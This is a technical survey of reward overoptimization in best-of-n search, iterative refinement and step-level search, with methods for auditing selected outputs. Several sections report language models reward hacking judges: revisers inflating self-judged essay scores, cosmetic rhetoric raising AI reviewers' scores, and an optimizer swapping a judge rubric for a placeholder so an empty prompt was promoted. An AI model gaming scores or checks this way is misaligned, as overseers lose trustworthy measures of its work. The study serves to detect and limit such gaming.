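### Simulated labels and very large searches

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter base policy. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. The largest best-of-n searches used n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

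With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum score or its variance-penalized score led to no overoptimization in this range, but optimizing the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

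These gains are measured at n = 12,500, which is probably far too much search for a single small reward model. A developer who had stopped near the point where more search starts to make that model's chosen answers worse would have gained less from an ensemble. The simulated noise was also unusually harmless because it flipped labels at random. If human annotators consistently favour long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

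### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and varied what the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

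The differences appeared once one reward model chose the best of n summaries and the others scored its choice:

| n | Score from the model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

About 89% of the apparent gain remains when models with the same pretraining do the scoring, but only about 76% remains with models that have different pretraining. Both shares stay almost constant from n = 4 to n = 64, as they would if the scores were jointly normal. The scores are inflated over this range, but there is no sign of overoptimization.

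The next table shows how often a summary chosen from 64 beat an ordinary sample, according to a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble has five members.

| Selection by | 220-million-parameter models | 3-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Average, same pretraining | 70.0% | 87.3% |
| Average, different pretraining | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Minimum, different pretraining | 72.7% | 88.3% |
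| Average minus one standard deviation, different pretraining | 73.1% | 89.5% |

Pretraining the reward models differently helped more than combining their scores with a cautious rule. For the larger models the plain average worked best, so most of the gain seems to come from independent errors cancelling out. A cautious rule may matter more in searches as large as those of Coste and colleagues, where the average failed.

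The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had a separate language model, PaLM 2, judge the outputs as well. It also rated outputs obtained with single reward models significantly worse than those obtained with ensembles. For summaries, its ratings confirmed the advantage of ensembles whose members had different pretraining, but for dialogue the differences between ensembles weren't significant.

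### Why reward models agree on mistakes

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining still failed when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the base policy than best-of-64 does. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of answers after training. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy, in which case they became shorter and left out numbers. Training with single members of the ensemble produced the same changes, so combining the members did not prevent them.

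If each reward model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, averaging k models divides the variance of the separate parts by k and leaves the shared part unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for policies optimized with a KL penalty. A growing ensemble leads to the same performance as the gold reward if the errors are unbiased, but converges on the biased reward if the models share a bias.

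Disagreement among reward models doesn't reflect the errors they share. Take five reward models whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Their average is typically off by about 0.92, but their scores for an answer have a standard deviation of only about 0.45. A thousand such models would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it would still be about 0.45, half the average's typical error of 0.89.

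Some shared errors come from the pretrained base. To save memory, many ensembles attach several small scoring layers to one network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten such layers on a single Gemma 2B model, with 20,480 trainable parameters between them. If the network represents a good answer and a bad one almost identically, each layer scores them nearly the same, so the layers disagree about equally on both. The base can also affect which answers a reward model prefers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a slight but statistically significant preference for text from the reward model's own base model.

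Other shared errors come from the comparisons used to train the reward models. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested whether adding a different opening to the same answer changed the model's preference. The base models had different biases before reward training, and training made those biases more alike. An ensemble of unrelated base models may therefore not help much if they all learn from the same data.

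### Newer estimates of uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods. Two are ensembles, one of scoring layers and one of adapters (small sets of extra weights added throughout the network). Another, called dropout, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The fourth puts a Bayesian linear model on top of the network's internal features and is the closest to kriging. For an answer with feature vector z, its uncertainty is

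√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H is a matrix built from the feature differences between the two answers in each training comparison. Like kriging's standard error, this grows in directions that the training data barely cover. Also like kriging's, it can be small where the model is wrong.

No method was best throughout. Starting from a network already trained as a reward model helped the two methods that keep the network fixed, and larger models tended to be overconfident. The evaluation used a fixed set of answer pairs, so it doesn't show how the estimates behave on answers that a search has selected. One of its calibration measures penalizes an interval only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so very wide intervals are rarely penalized. The paper therefore also scores how often confident predictions are right.

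*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly found that dropout and ensembles generally helped identify reliable predictions, but not consistently across three preference datasets. In an engineering test on simulated car-bumper crashes, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found that a ten-model ensemble predicted better than dropout, with a mean error of 2.9% against 4.5%, but understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, as measured by how often its intervals contained the true value. Dropout's intervals were wide enough. The test had only two design variables, but it shows that the more accurate model can have the worse error estimate.

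### Penalizing unfamiliar features

Yu and colleagues avoid the cost of an ensemble by estimating how unfamiliar an answer is to a single reward model. Their method works like this:

1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers.
2. Sample answers from the base policy to training questions from GSM8K. These answers need no labels.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict the features of each answer, then freeze it.
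4. For a new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. Put the distances and the rewards on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The second network should predict well on answers like those it trained on and badly on others. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the same kind of prediction error as a bonus to encourage exploration. Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty instead, much as ŷ − κs reverses the sign of the uncertainty term in an optimistic infill criterion.

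They tested the method with the small reward model OASST. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512:

| Problem set | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

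On GSM8K, the combined score removes most of the decline and also outperforms the reward model alone at its best n.

### Typical answers or corrected scores

The middle column, which shows selection by the penalty alone, makes the result harder to interpret. This method ignores the reward and returns the most typical-looking candidate, yet it accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained on GSM8K at n = 512. On the other two problem sets, adding the reward made the results worse. If the penalty worked mainly by correcting the reward model's errors, it should be of little use without the reward.

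Formatting may explain part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty alone filters out answers that ignore this format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000 and the combined score moved it to 996th, but that answer also lacked the required format. Among the six example answers in the paper, the correct ones use the format and the wrong ones don't, so it is unclear from these examples whether the penalty detects wrong answers or only badly formatted ones. Removing badly formatted answers before each method makes its choice would help distinguish the two.

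Majority voting would be another useful comparison, since it also favours typical answers but doesn't use a reward. The paper's additional baselines, soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and chi-squared regularization, all rely on the reward model's scores.

The choice of features matters. Accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9% when the second network predicted the output of a randomly initialized network, compared with 81.0% in the matching test with reward-model features. But a more accurate second network gave a worse penalty. The versions that predicted the features best ended at 78% to 80% accuracy, and simpler versions at 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues think this happened because a network that predicts too well also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers. A developer therefore needs some correctness labels, not just the training loss, to choose the network.

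The paper's proof doesn't settle the question either. It represents answers as vectors and assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar directions and the true reward doesn't depend on the others. Under these assumptions, all error comes from unfamiliar features, so penalizing them is bound to help. In practice, a reward model can also be wrong about familiar answers. If the base policy often makes the same plausible mistake, the second network learns to predict its features, and the penalty stays small however badly the reward model overrates the mistake.

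Kriging has a better basis for estimating uncertainty, because its standard error is low near designs that engineers have tested. The second network trains on answers that nobody has rated, so a low penalty on an answer shows only that the base policy often writes similar ones.

Penalizing uncertain rewards can also reject a good answer because it is unusual. This could seriously hurt results on hard problems, where good answers are rare and a large search is most useful. If the base policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the correct solution may well look less typical than the common mistakes.

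### Testing an error estimate on selected answers

Testing an uncertainty estimate only on random samples isn't enough. In the earlier example with one overrated answer in a thousand, an estimate that missed only those answers would be right on 99.9% of random samples but would not protect best-of-1,000 from them.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) show that disagreement between reward models predicts quality much better on some answers than on others. They trained two reward models with different seeds and compared their disagreement with the score from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples, so disagreement barely predicted quality there, but it was −0.70 on answers from a language model they had trained to provoke disagreement. Best-of-n winners belong to neither group, so a developer would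 have to measure the correlation for them separately.

Even that correlation could mislead, because a penalty should predict the reward model's *error* rather than low quality. A bad answer that already has a low score needs no penalty. Comparing answers with similar proxy rewards avoids this problem, since the worse answer is then the more overrated one.

The comparison should also be between answers to the same prompt. Hard prompts may produce both large errors and large disagreement, which would make the estimate look good across a whole dataset. But best-of-n only ever chooses among answers to one prompt, so an estimate that merely identifies hard prompts can't improve the choice. A direct test could work like this:

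1. Fix n and the strength of the penalty using a separate set of prompts.
2. For each test prompt, draw n answers and find the winner by plain score and the winner by penalized score.
3. Where the winners differ, ask trusted raters which is better, without telling them which rule chose which.
4. Keep the penalty only if raters clearly prefer its choices.

If the winners differ on 100 prompts and raters prefer the penalized choice on 60 of them, the result is about two standard errors better than chance. The developer should repeat the test at the largest n in use, because a bigger search is more likely to find answers whose errors the uncertainty estimate misses. Raters should also record very bad answers, which a preference count can hide. The test should include simple rules, such as rejecting badly formatted answers, because a complicated penalty is worthwhile only if it beats them.

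Raters' scores for the selected answers would also show whether the uncertainty estimate works as a standard error. After converting rewards to the rating scale, the developer can divide each error (reward minus rating) by its estimated size, as Jones and colleagues did for kriging. If the ratios are mostly positive, the reward model still tends to overrate the selected answers. If many exceed 3, the uncertainty estimate is too small for those answers.

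Disagreement can also guide the collection of new training data, as it does in engineering, where the disputed cases are tested first. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons, each pairing an ordinary answer with one that their attack had found, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. They labelled the ordinary answer as better in every pair without asking a human, although some of the answers the attack found might have been good.

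## Evidence on iterative refinement and step-by-step search

In best-of-n, every candidate comes from the base policy, so no answer depends on the scores of the others. In iterative refinement, the language model rewrites the last round's winner, so an error in one round's scores affects what the model writes in the next. The reviser may also see the judge's criticism, which can reveal what the judge rewards. Four procedures differ in what they pass from one round to the next:

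| Procedure | What the model sees before writing again | How the procedure uses scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Only the original prompt | Once, to choose among finished answers |
| Score-guided revision | The best earlier answer, sometimes with its score | Every round, to choose what to revise |
| Critique-guided revision | An earlier answer and the judge's comments on it | Sometimes not at all, if each new version replaces the last |
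| Search over partial answers | An unfinished answer that scored well | After every step, to choose what to continue |

Blind resampling followed by a choice of the top scorer is simply best-of-n.

### How search accumulates over rounds

Suppose a loop writes four drafts, keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, writes four revisions of it, and continues for five rounds. Compared with picking one of the four at random each round, picking the top scorer makes a text at most four times as likely to be kept, so a sequence of kept texts over five rounds can become up to 4^5 = 1,024 times as likely. Each round of best-of-4 adds log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats, of KL divergence from the random loop, for a total of about 3.2 nats.

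| Search | Samples | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 20 | 1,024 | 3.2 | Random choice each round |
| Best-of-20 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | Base policy |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 64 | 3.2 | Base policy |

The loop therefore searches as hard as best-of-64, measured by KL divergence, for the price of 20 samples. Its largest density ratio is higher still. If the random-choice loop returns some overrated text once in 10,000 runs, the selective loop could return it in up to 10% of runs. Best-of-20 returns an equally rare base-policy answer at most 0.2% of the time. (The KL figure describes the whole path. The final answer on its own can have moved less, because several paths may lead to the same text.)

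Even these figures leave out the effect of revising. The random-choice loop still revises its text four times, and its output may look nothing like an ordinary answer from the base policy. An answer's full density ratio is the product of two factors:

(selective loop ÷ random-choice loop) × (random-choice loop ÷ base policy)

The limit of 1,024 applies only to the first factor. The second factor has no upper limit that can be calculated from n and the number of rounds. For example, if one in 1,000 base-policy answers ends with a summary and every revised answer does, the second factor is 1,000 for answers with summaries, even without any selection.

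In step-by-step search, the accumulated bound covers the whole shift from the base policy, because choosing each continuation at random would produce an ordinary sample from that policy. Beirami and colleagues analyse this case for language models, using best-of-n selection on one block of text at a time. *CoDe* (2025) applies the same idea to image generation and gives the bound as the number of selection rounds times (log n − (n−1)/n).

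That bound grows quickly. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper bounds for a method that selects after every 16 tokens. With two candidates per block the bound is 2.9 nats, and with 16 it is 27.7. Generating 16 candidates for every block takes about as many tokens as writing 16 full answers, yet best-of-16 diverges from the original model by only 1.8 nats. Best-of-n would need about three trillion samples to reach 27.7. The true divergence may be well below the bound, since candidates for a short block are often identical, but developers still can't take an n that is safe for finished answers and use it at every step.

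### What revision does without a reward model

Some experiments isolate the effect of revising by asking for a new version without useful feedback. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, had GPT-4o propose research ideas that continue an existing paper. Revising with critique moved the ideas further from the source paper, measured by distance between text embeddings. Revising without critique produced about half or more of that extra distance with GPT-4o, and a third to two-fifths with the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

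Unguided revision can also make answers worse. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers became longer with repeated revision, and the ninth revision beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Keeping a revision only when a judge preferred it gave much better results, and the fourth revision beat the original every time. This result is partly by construction, because the loop discards any revision the judge doesn't prefer.

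Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested how much a model gains from seeing its failed attempt. Small Qwen models wrote short programs and had up to eight retries when a program failed its tests. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Model size | Blind resampling | Failed program and a bare notice of failure | Failed program and test results | Test results and written reflection |
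|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Adding test results to the bare notice had no measurable effect. Models shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Verma calls this anchoring. It did less harm as first attempts improved, so these results probably have little bearing on today's strongest models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of tokens, two well-known critique methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, did worse than a majority vote over independent answers.

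Training a model to revise its answers can make revision more effective than independent sampling. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on sequences of wrong answers that ended in a correct one. On competition mathematics, a chain of revisions then narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. But the model had been trained to revise only wrong answers, and it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. If each revision also fixed 20% of wrong answers, accuracy would settle at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.38), or 34%, as the chain grew. Because a revision could undo a correct answer, Snell and colleagues chose among all the answers in a chain instead of returning the last.

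### When the judge's scores and human ratings diverge

Pan and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge's scores with human ratings during refinement. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One language model rewrote each essay five times and also served as the judge, using the same rubric in both roles. Three human annotators rated each version from 1 to 10, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence.

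With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation scores were the only ones that kept rising from both the judge and the human raters. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but human ratings improved in the later rounds, so the evidence of actual harm comes from GPT-3.5, the weaker model.

This loop produced one revision per round and kept it without choosing among candidates, so the selection calculation above gives a KL divergence of zero. The entire gap between the judge and humans came from the revising and judging.

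Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The gap was clear when both saw one round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ratings.

The researchers suspect that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the shortcuts didn't work on the second copy, which was also the same model. The shared conversation seems to matter more. But the study used 23 essays and two old models, so a gap that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

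A more recent experiment looks much more favourable to refinement. *AppliedScientist* (2026) revised 30 research papers over five rounds, guided by an AI reviewer. The average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, counting each paper's best revision, and a second AI reviewer's scores also rose. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the gains are genuine. However, choosing each paper's best revision by the same reviewer's score can overstate the gain (the winner's curse), and the second reviewer's scores are weak support. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores correlate at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, and purely cosmetic rewriting can raise them.

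A judge from a different model family can also be fooled. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma model on its own judgments of mathematics answers. A Qwen judge also checked three of the runs. In two of them, the share of wrong answers Qwen accepted rose from about 35% to over 60%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. These results come from training, which can search much harder than five rounds of revision.

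The size of the effect also depends on which model does the rewriting. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), rewriting by Claude Opus 4.8 raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.29 points on average, compared with 0.02 for GPT-5.5. Most of the gain from repeated rewriting came by the second round, so a developer can't conclude that an early gain was a real improvement just because the score levels off after two rounds.

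### Search guided by step-level reward models

A step-level reward model, often called a process reward model, scores unfinished solutions. In beam search, the language model writes several possible first steps, the search keeps the few that the reward model scores highest, and the language model continues each of them in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems, with budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often worse at large ones. Its accuracy fell as the budget grew on the easiest two of five difficulty levels, but it stayed ahead of best-of-n on the third and fourth. Some high-scoring solutions contained repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The best-of-n baseline added up the scores of all solutions with the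 same final answer, which gave it the protection of voting.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal with two other 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved by search with a step-level reward model was over 20 percentage points higher than by sampling when each produced one solution, but about 5 points lower when each produced 32. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined, the language model had written steps that could lead to the right answer and the scorer had discarded all of them.

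That comparison favors plain sampling, which gets credit for any correct solution without having to identify it. This advantage may also explain part of a conflict with the earlier study. Yu, Li and Wang broke down one model's results on competition problems by difficulty. With 32 solutions each, search with a step-level reward model trailed sampling by 12 points on the easiest of five levels and by 38 to 44 points on the hardest three. Snell and colleagues found that search performance declined on easy problems but stayed ahead of best-of-n on fairly hard ones. Sampling probably benefits most from the extra credit on hard problems, where a real selection method would have to find a rare correct answer among many wrong ones.

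Small searches can still help. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A step-level reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points at a beam width of four, the widest they tested. When they used the language model's own confidence as the score instead, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two.

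Dalal and colleagues also propose a maximum useful number of candidates per step:

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

Here Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error. The limit is about 3 when Δ = σ and 16 when Δ = 2.33σ. But the formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many the model writes. If the share of correct candidates stays constant and the errors are normal with equal spread, accuracy keeps rising with the number of candidates. The formula therefore does not reliably estimate the turning point, and the experiments with the step-level reward model could not test it because they never reached a decline.

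Step-by-step search carries an extra risk because mistakes compound. If each step has a 2% chance of discarding every partial solution that could still succeed, a 40-step search has only a 45% chance of keeping one to the end. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a general version of this for normally distributed errors. A wider beam reduces the risk, because more bad candidates must outscore every good one before the search loses them all, but it doesn't remove it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem on which beam search fails unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

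Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. Similar solutions probably share the same scoring error, so keeping two of them gives little protection against it. The method subtracts a penalty from the set's total score. For two solutions, the penalty is 2 units if they are identical and 1.41 if they are completely different. This improved step-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other approaches in 14 of 16 settings. The method needs only a measure of similarity, whereas the penalties on uncertain rewards need an estimate of which individual scores are wrong.

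### A stress test that found no exploitation

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, looked for a specific exploit and mostly didn't find it. A language model designed machine-learning programs for six datasets and gave reasons for its choices, such as "this feature is important". To test each claim, a verifier reversed the choice, for example by removing the feature and retraining, and measured how much accuracy fell. The verifier's score was the average drop over the claims it tested.

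A model can raise an average like this by dropping claims that don't matter. If two of eight claims matter, deleting one of the other six raises the average by a seventh, and deleting all six quadruples it. The search maximized accuracy plus λ times the verifier's score, and the researchers raised λ to see whether the model would start making fewer claims.

They measured search pressure with the ratio

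ρ = average of (λ × verifier's score) / standard deviation of accuracy

where both quantities cover all the programs proposed in a run. In the system's normal configuration ρ was at most 0.09, so the absence of exploitation there meant very little. The researchers then raised it to about 42 on one dataset and 64 on another. The number of claims still showed no significant decline on any dataset, nor did it in longer runs with a different search rule.

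At the two highest settings of λ, the verifier changed which program the search finally chose in 72% to 78% of runs. This is stronger evidence that the verifier influenced the search than the high ratio ρ, because a verifier that gave every program the same large score would also produce a high ρ. Despite this influence, the model didn't find the shortcut.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless call the null result "largely structural". The feedback reported scores but not the number of claims, so the model had little chance to infer how the two were related. Each run contained at most 38 proposals. The working version of the verifier also tested some claims in groups, so deleting one didn't always raise the score. With 15 runs per dataset, the tests could detect only strong trends.

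A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, the model cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. The shortcut was therefore available, but the search hadn't found it. Critique-guided revision could make it easier to find, because a written critique may identify which feature of the answer lowers its score.

In another test, the model could check how much a feature mattered before submitting its claims. On one dataset, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on unseen data fell by more than half. Special scoring rules for small programs may explain part of that fall. The whole experiment involves one language model and a verifier that runs real tests, so it is only indirect evidence about learned reward models. It does show that failing to observe exploitation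 is informative only if the search had enough pressure, feedback and time to find it.

### Safeguards borrowed from trust regions

A trust-region method returns to the last tested design when a step fails. Refinement can do the same by keeping the original draft and returning it if no revision is better. *POaaS* (2026), a system that rewrites users' prompts, leaves a prompt alone if it already looks good. Keeping the original takes little extra compute and would prevent many of the losses in Snell and colleagues' revision chains. But if the same reward model makes the comparison, it will score an overrated revision above the original, so the safeguard fails when overoptimization occurs.

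Limiting total change is less dependable. *POaaS* rejects a rewrite that is too long or whose wording differs too much from the original. Measuring change from the original rather than from the previous round matters, because five rounds that each replace 10% of the text can replace 41% of it in total. A length limit would also have restrained the growth in length that *Refine-n-Judge* reports. However, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that limiting edits doesn't limit the change in behaviour, since one added line in a prompt can alter every answer. A tight limit also keeps the reviser close to a bad first draft, which hurt the small models in Verma's experiment.

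The most valuable safeguard is to test each revision against something the reviser has not seen, as a trust-region method checks each step against the true objective. Several systems that refine *prompts* do this, because they can run a new prompt on held-out questions with known answers. *STEVE* (2026) accepts a new prompt only if it preserves performance on a separate set of examples, and removing that check made its results worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that issues a warning when the score rises on training cases but not on held-out cases.

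An earlier prototype of that system shows why the scoring software needs checking too. The optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The software silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating, which lowered the measured error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the empty prompt as its best version. A simple rule that rejects missing ratings would have prevented the promotion, and in Wahi's later design such mechanical checks take precedence over the language-model judge.

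A strict acceptance test can reject almost every revision. *TextReg* (2026) found that prompt changes on GSM8K almost never passed a rule against any drop in validation accuracy, so it allowed drops of up to 1%. If each revision is compared with the previous version, twelve such drops could add up to a loss of nearly 12%. Comparing each revision with the best version so far avoids this. Repeated testing also gives bad revisions more chances to pass by luck. If a harmful revision has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five will pass.

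Refining a single essay or piece of advice is harder to protect, because there are no held-out questions with known answers. Having people rate every revision would come closest to a true test, but it is usually too expensive. The judge that Pan and colleagues ran without the conversation history is a cheap partial substitute and should be easy to add to most loops. Its comments should not go back to the reviser. Wahi warns that a reviser that remembers a grader's objections can learn to satisfy the grader instead of improving the work. One written critique can reveal more about how the grader scores than five accept-or-reject decisions, because it can explicitly describe a shortcut to a higher score.

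## Audits of selected outputs as a limit on search

A developer can't check every best-of-n answer before a user sees it, but can check a sample before choosing n. The sample should consist of answers that the search selects, because a large search concentrates the reward model's errors in them. Trusted ratings of these answers at different values of n show directly whether more search helps.

### A ratio test for doubling n

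Doubling n is a convenient step to test, and the developer can test it like this:

1. For each test prompt, draw 2n answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the top scorer among the first n answers and the top scorer among all 2n.
3. If these are different answers, have trusted raters rate both without telling them which is which.
4. Average the change in rating and the change in score over all prompts, counting a prompt as zero if its winner stayed the same.

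The test statistic is then

ratio = (true reward at 2n − true reward at n) / (proxy reward at 2n − proxy reward at n)

Ratings and scores come in different units, so the developer first divides each by its standard deviation among ordinary answers to the same prompt. On that scale, if ratings and scores are jointly normal, the ratio equals their correlation at every n. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, it is always 0.71. A ratio far below the correlation on ordinary answers is therefore a sign that the reward model is less reliable on selected answers than on ordinary ones.

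The proxy gains below are what normally distributed scores would produce, and the true gains are invented.

| Step | True gain | Proxy gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 16 to 32 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 | n may grow |
| n = 100 to 200 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.08 | Stay at 100 |

The proxy gains look similar, but the second doubling buys almost no true quality for twice the computation. A small true gain alone would be weaker evidence of trouble, because gains shrink as n grows even with a perfect reward model. The ratio allows for this. (The original ratio test would also have shrunk the trust region at 0.08.)

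If the paired differences in true reward have a standard deviation of 1, estimating these gains with a 95% margin of 0.05 takes (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,540 prompts. The overall top scorer is equally likely to be in either half of the pool, so only about 770 of those prompts need ratings, two each. With this margin, the first true gain is clearly positive. The second lies between −0.03 and 0.07, so the doubling might have done slight harm. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 9,600 prompts.

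New prompts are usually a better use of the budget than repeated searches on old ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates that about two samples per problem are enough when the goal is a benchmark average.

### Two ways to certify best-of-100

Even when search improves answers on average, it can still often return faults, meaning bad answers that the reward model overrates. A developer might want 95% confidence that at most 5% of best-of-100 answers are faults.

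The developer can label ordinary samples from the base policy. Best-of-100 makes faults at most 100 times as common, so to keep the fault rate among selected outputs below about 0.05, the developer needs to show that the rate among ordinary samples is no higher than about 0.0005. If m labeled samples contain no faults, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/m, so this takes about 6,000 samples without a fault.

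The other approach is to run best-of-100 on a sample of prompts and label only the winners. If 5% of winners were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 59 of them would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. About 60 winners with no faults are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate among winners is below 5%.

The first method needs a hundred times as many labels because it has to assume that the search will return any faulty answer among the draws. It also uses most of its labels on answers that the search would never return. At n = 1,000, the first method would need about 60,000 labels, while the second would still need 60.

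However, the second certificate holds only for the n, prompt mix, base policy and reward model used in the test. Labels on ordinary samples are more reusable because they give a limit for any n and, if the raters recorded quality, the developer can rescore the same answers after changing the reward model.

The certificate from winners gives weaker limits for other values of n. A best-of-200 winner is the higher-scoring of two best-of-100 winners, so doubling n can at most double the fault rate, to 10%. Halving n is less safe, because a 5% limit at n = 100 allows a rate of up to 22% at n = 50. When two best-of-50 winners are both faults, best-of-100 must return a fault, and this happens at least as often as the square of the best-of-50 fault rate. The higher rate at n = 50 could happen if good answers usually outscore the faults only in the larger search.

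Sixty labels are also the minimum. If the true fault rate is 1%, the chance of 59 faultless labels is only 55%, so an acceptable search would fail the test almost half the time. A test with 93 labels can allow one fault and give the same guarantee, and the acceptable search would then pass 76% of the time. The developer has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of faults in advance, because adding labels until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

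### Testing several values of n

A developer who tests eight unsafe values of n at 95% confidence has up to a 34% chance of certifying at least one by luck, if the tests are independent. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for avoiding this. Applied to best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate values of n and choose a maximum fault rate, such as 5%.
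2. For each n, start from the hypothesis that the fault rate is too high.
3. Calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing so few faults if the rate were exactly at the maximum.
4. Certify the values of n whose p-values are small enough, using a rule that keeps the chance of *any* false certification below 5%.

The simplest rule for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the candidates. With eight candidates, each needs a p-value below 0.625%, which requires 99 faultless labels instead of 59. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the extra labels. The developer chooses an order before seeing any labels, tests each n at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary, because the developer can certify an unsafe n only if the earliest unsafe n in the order wrongly passes.

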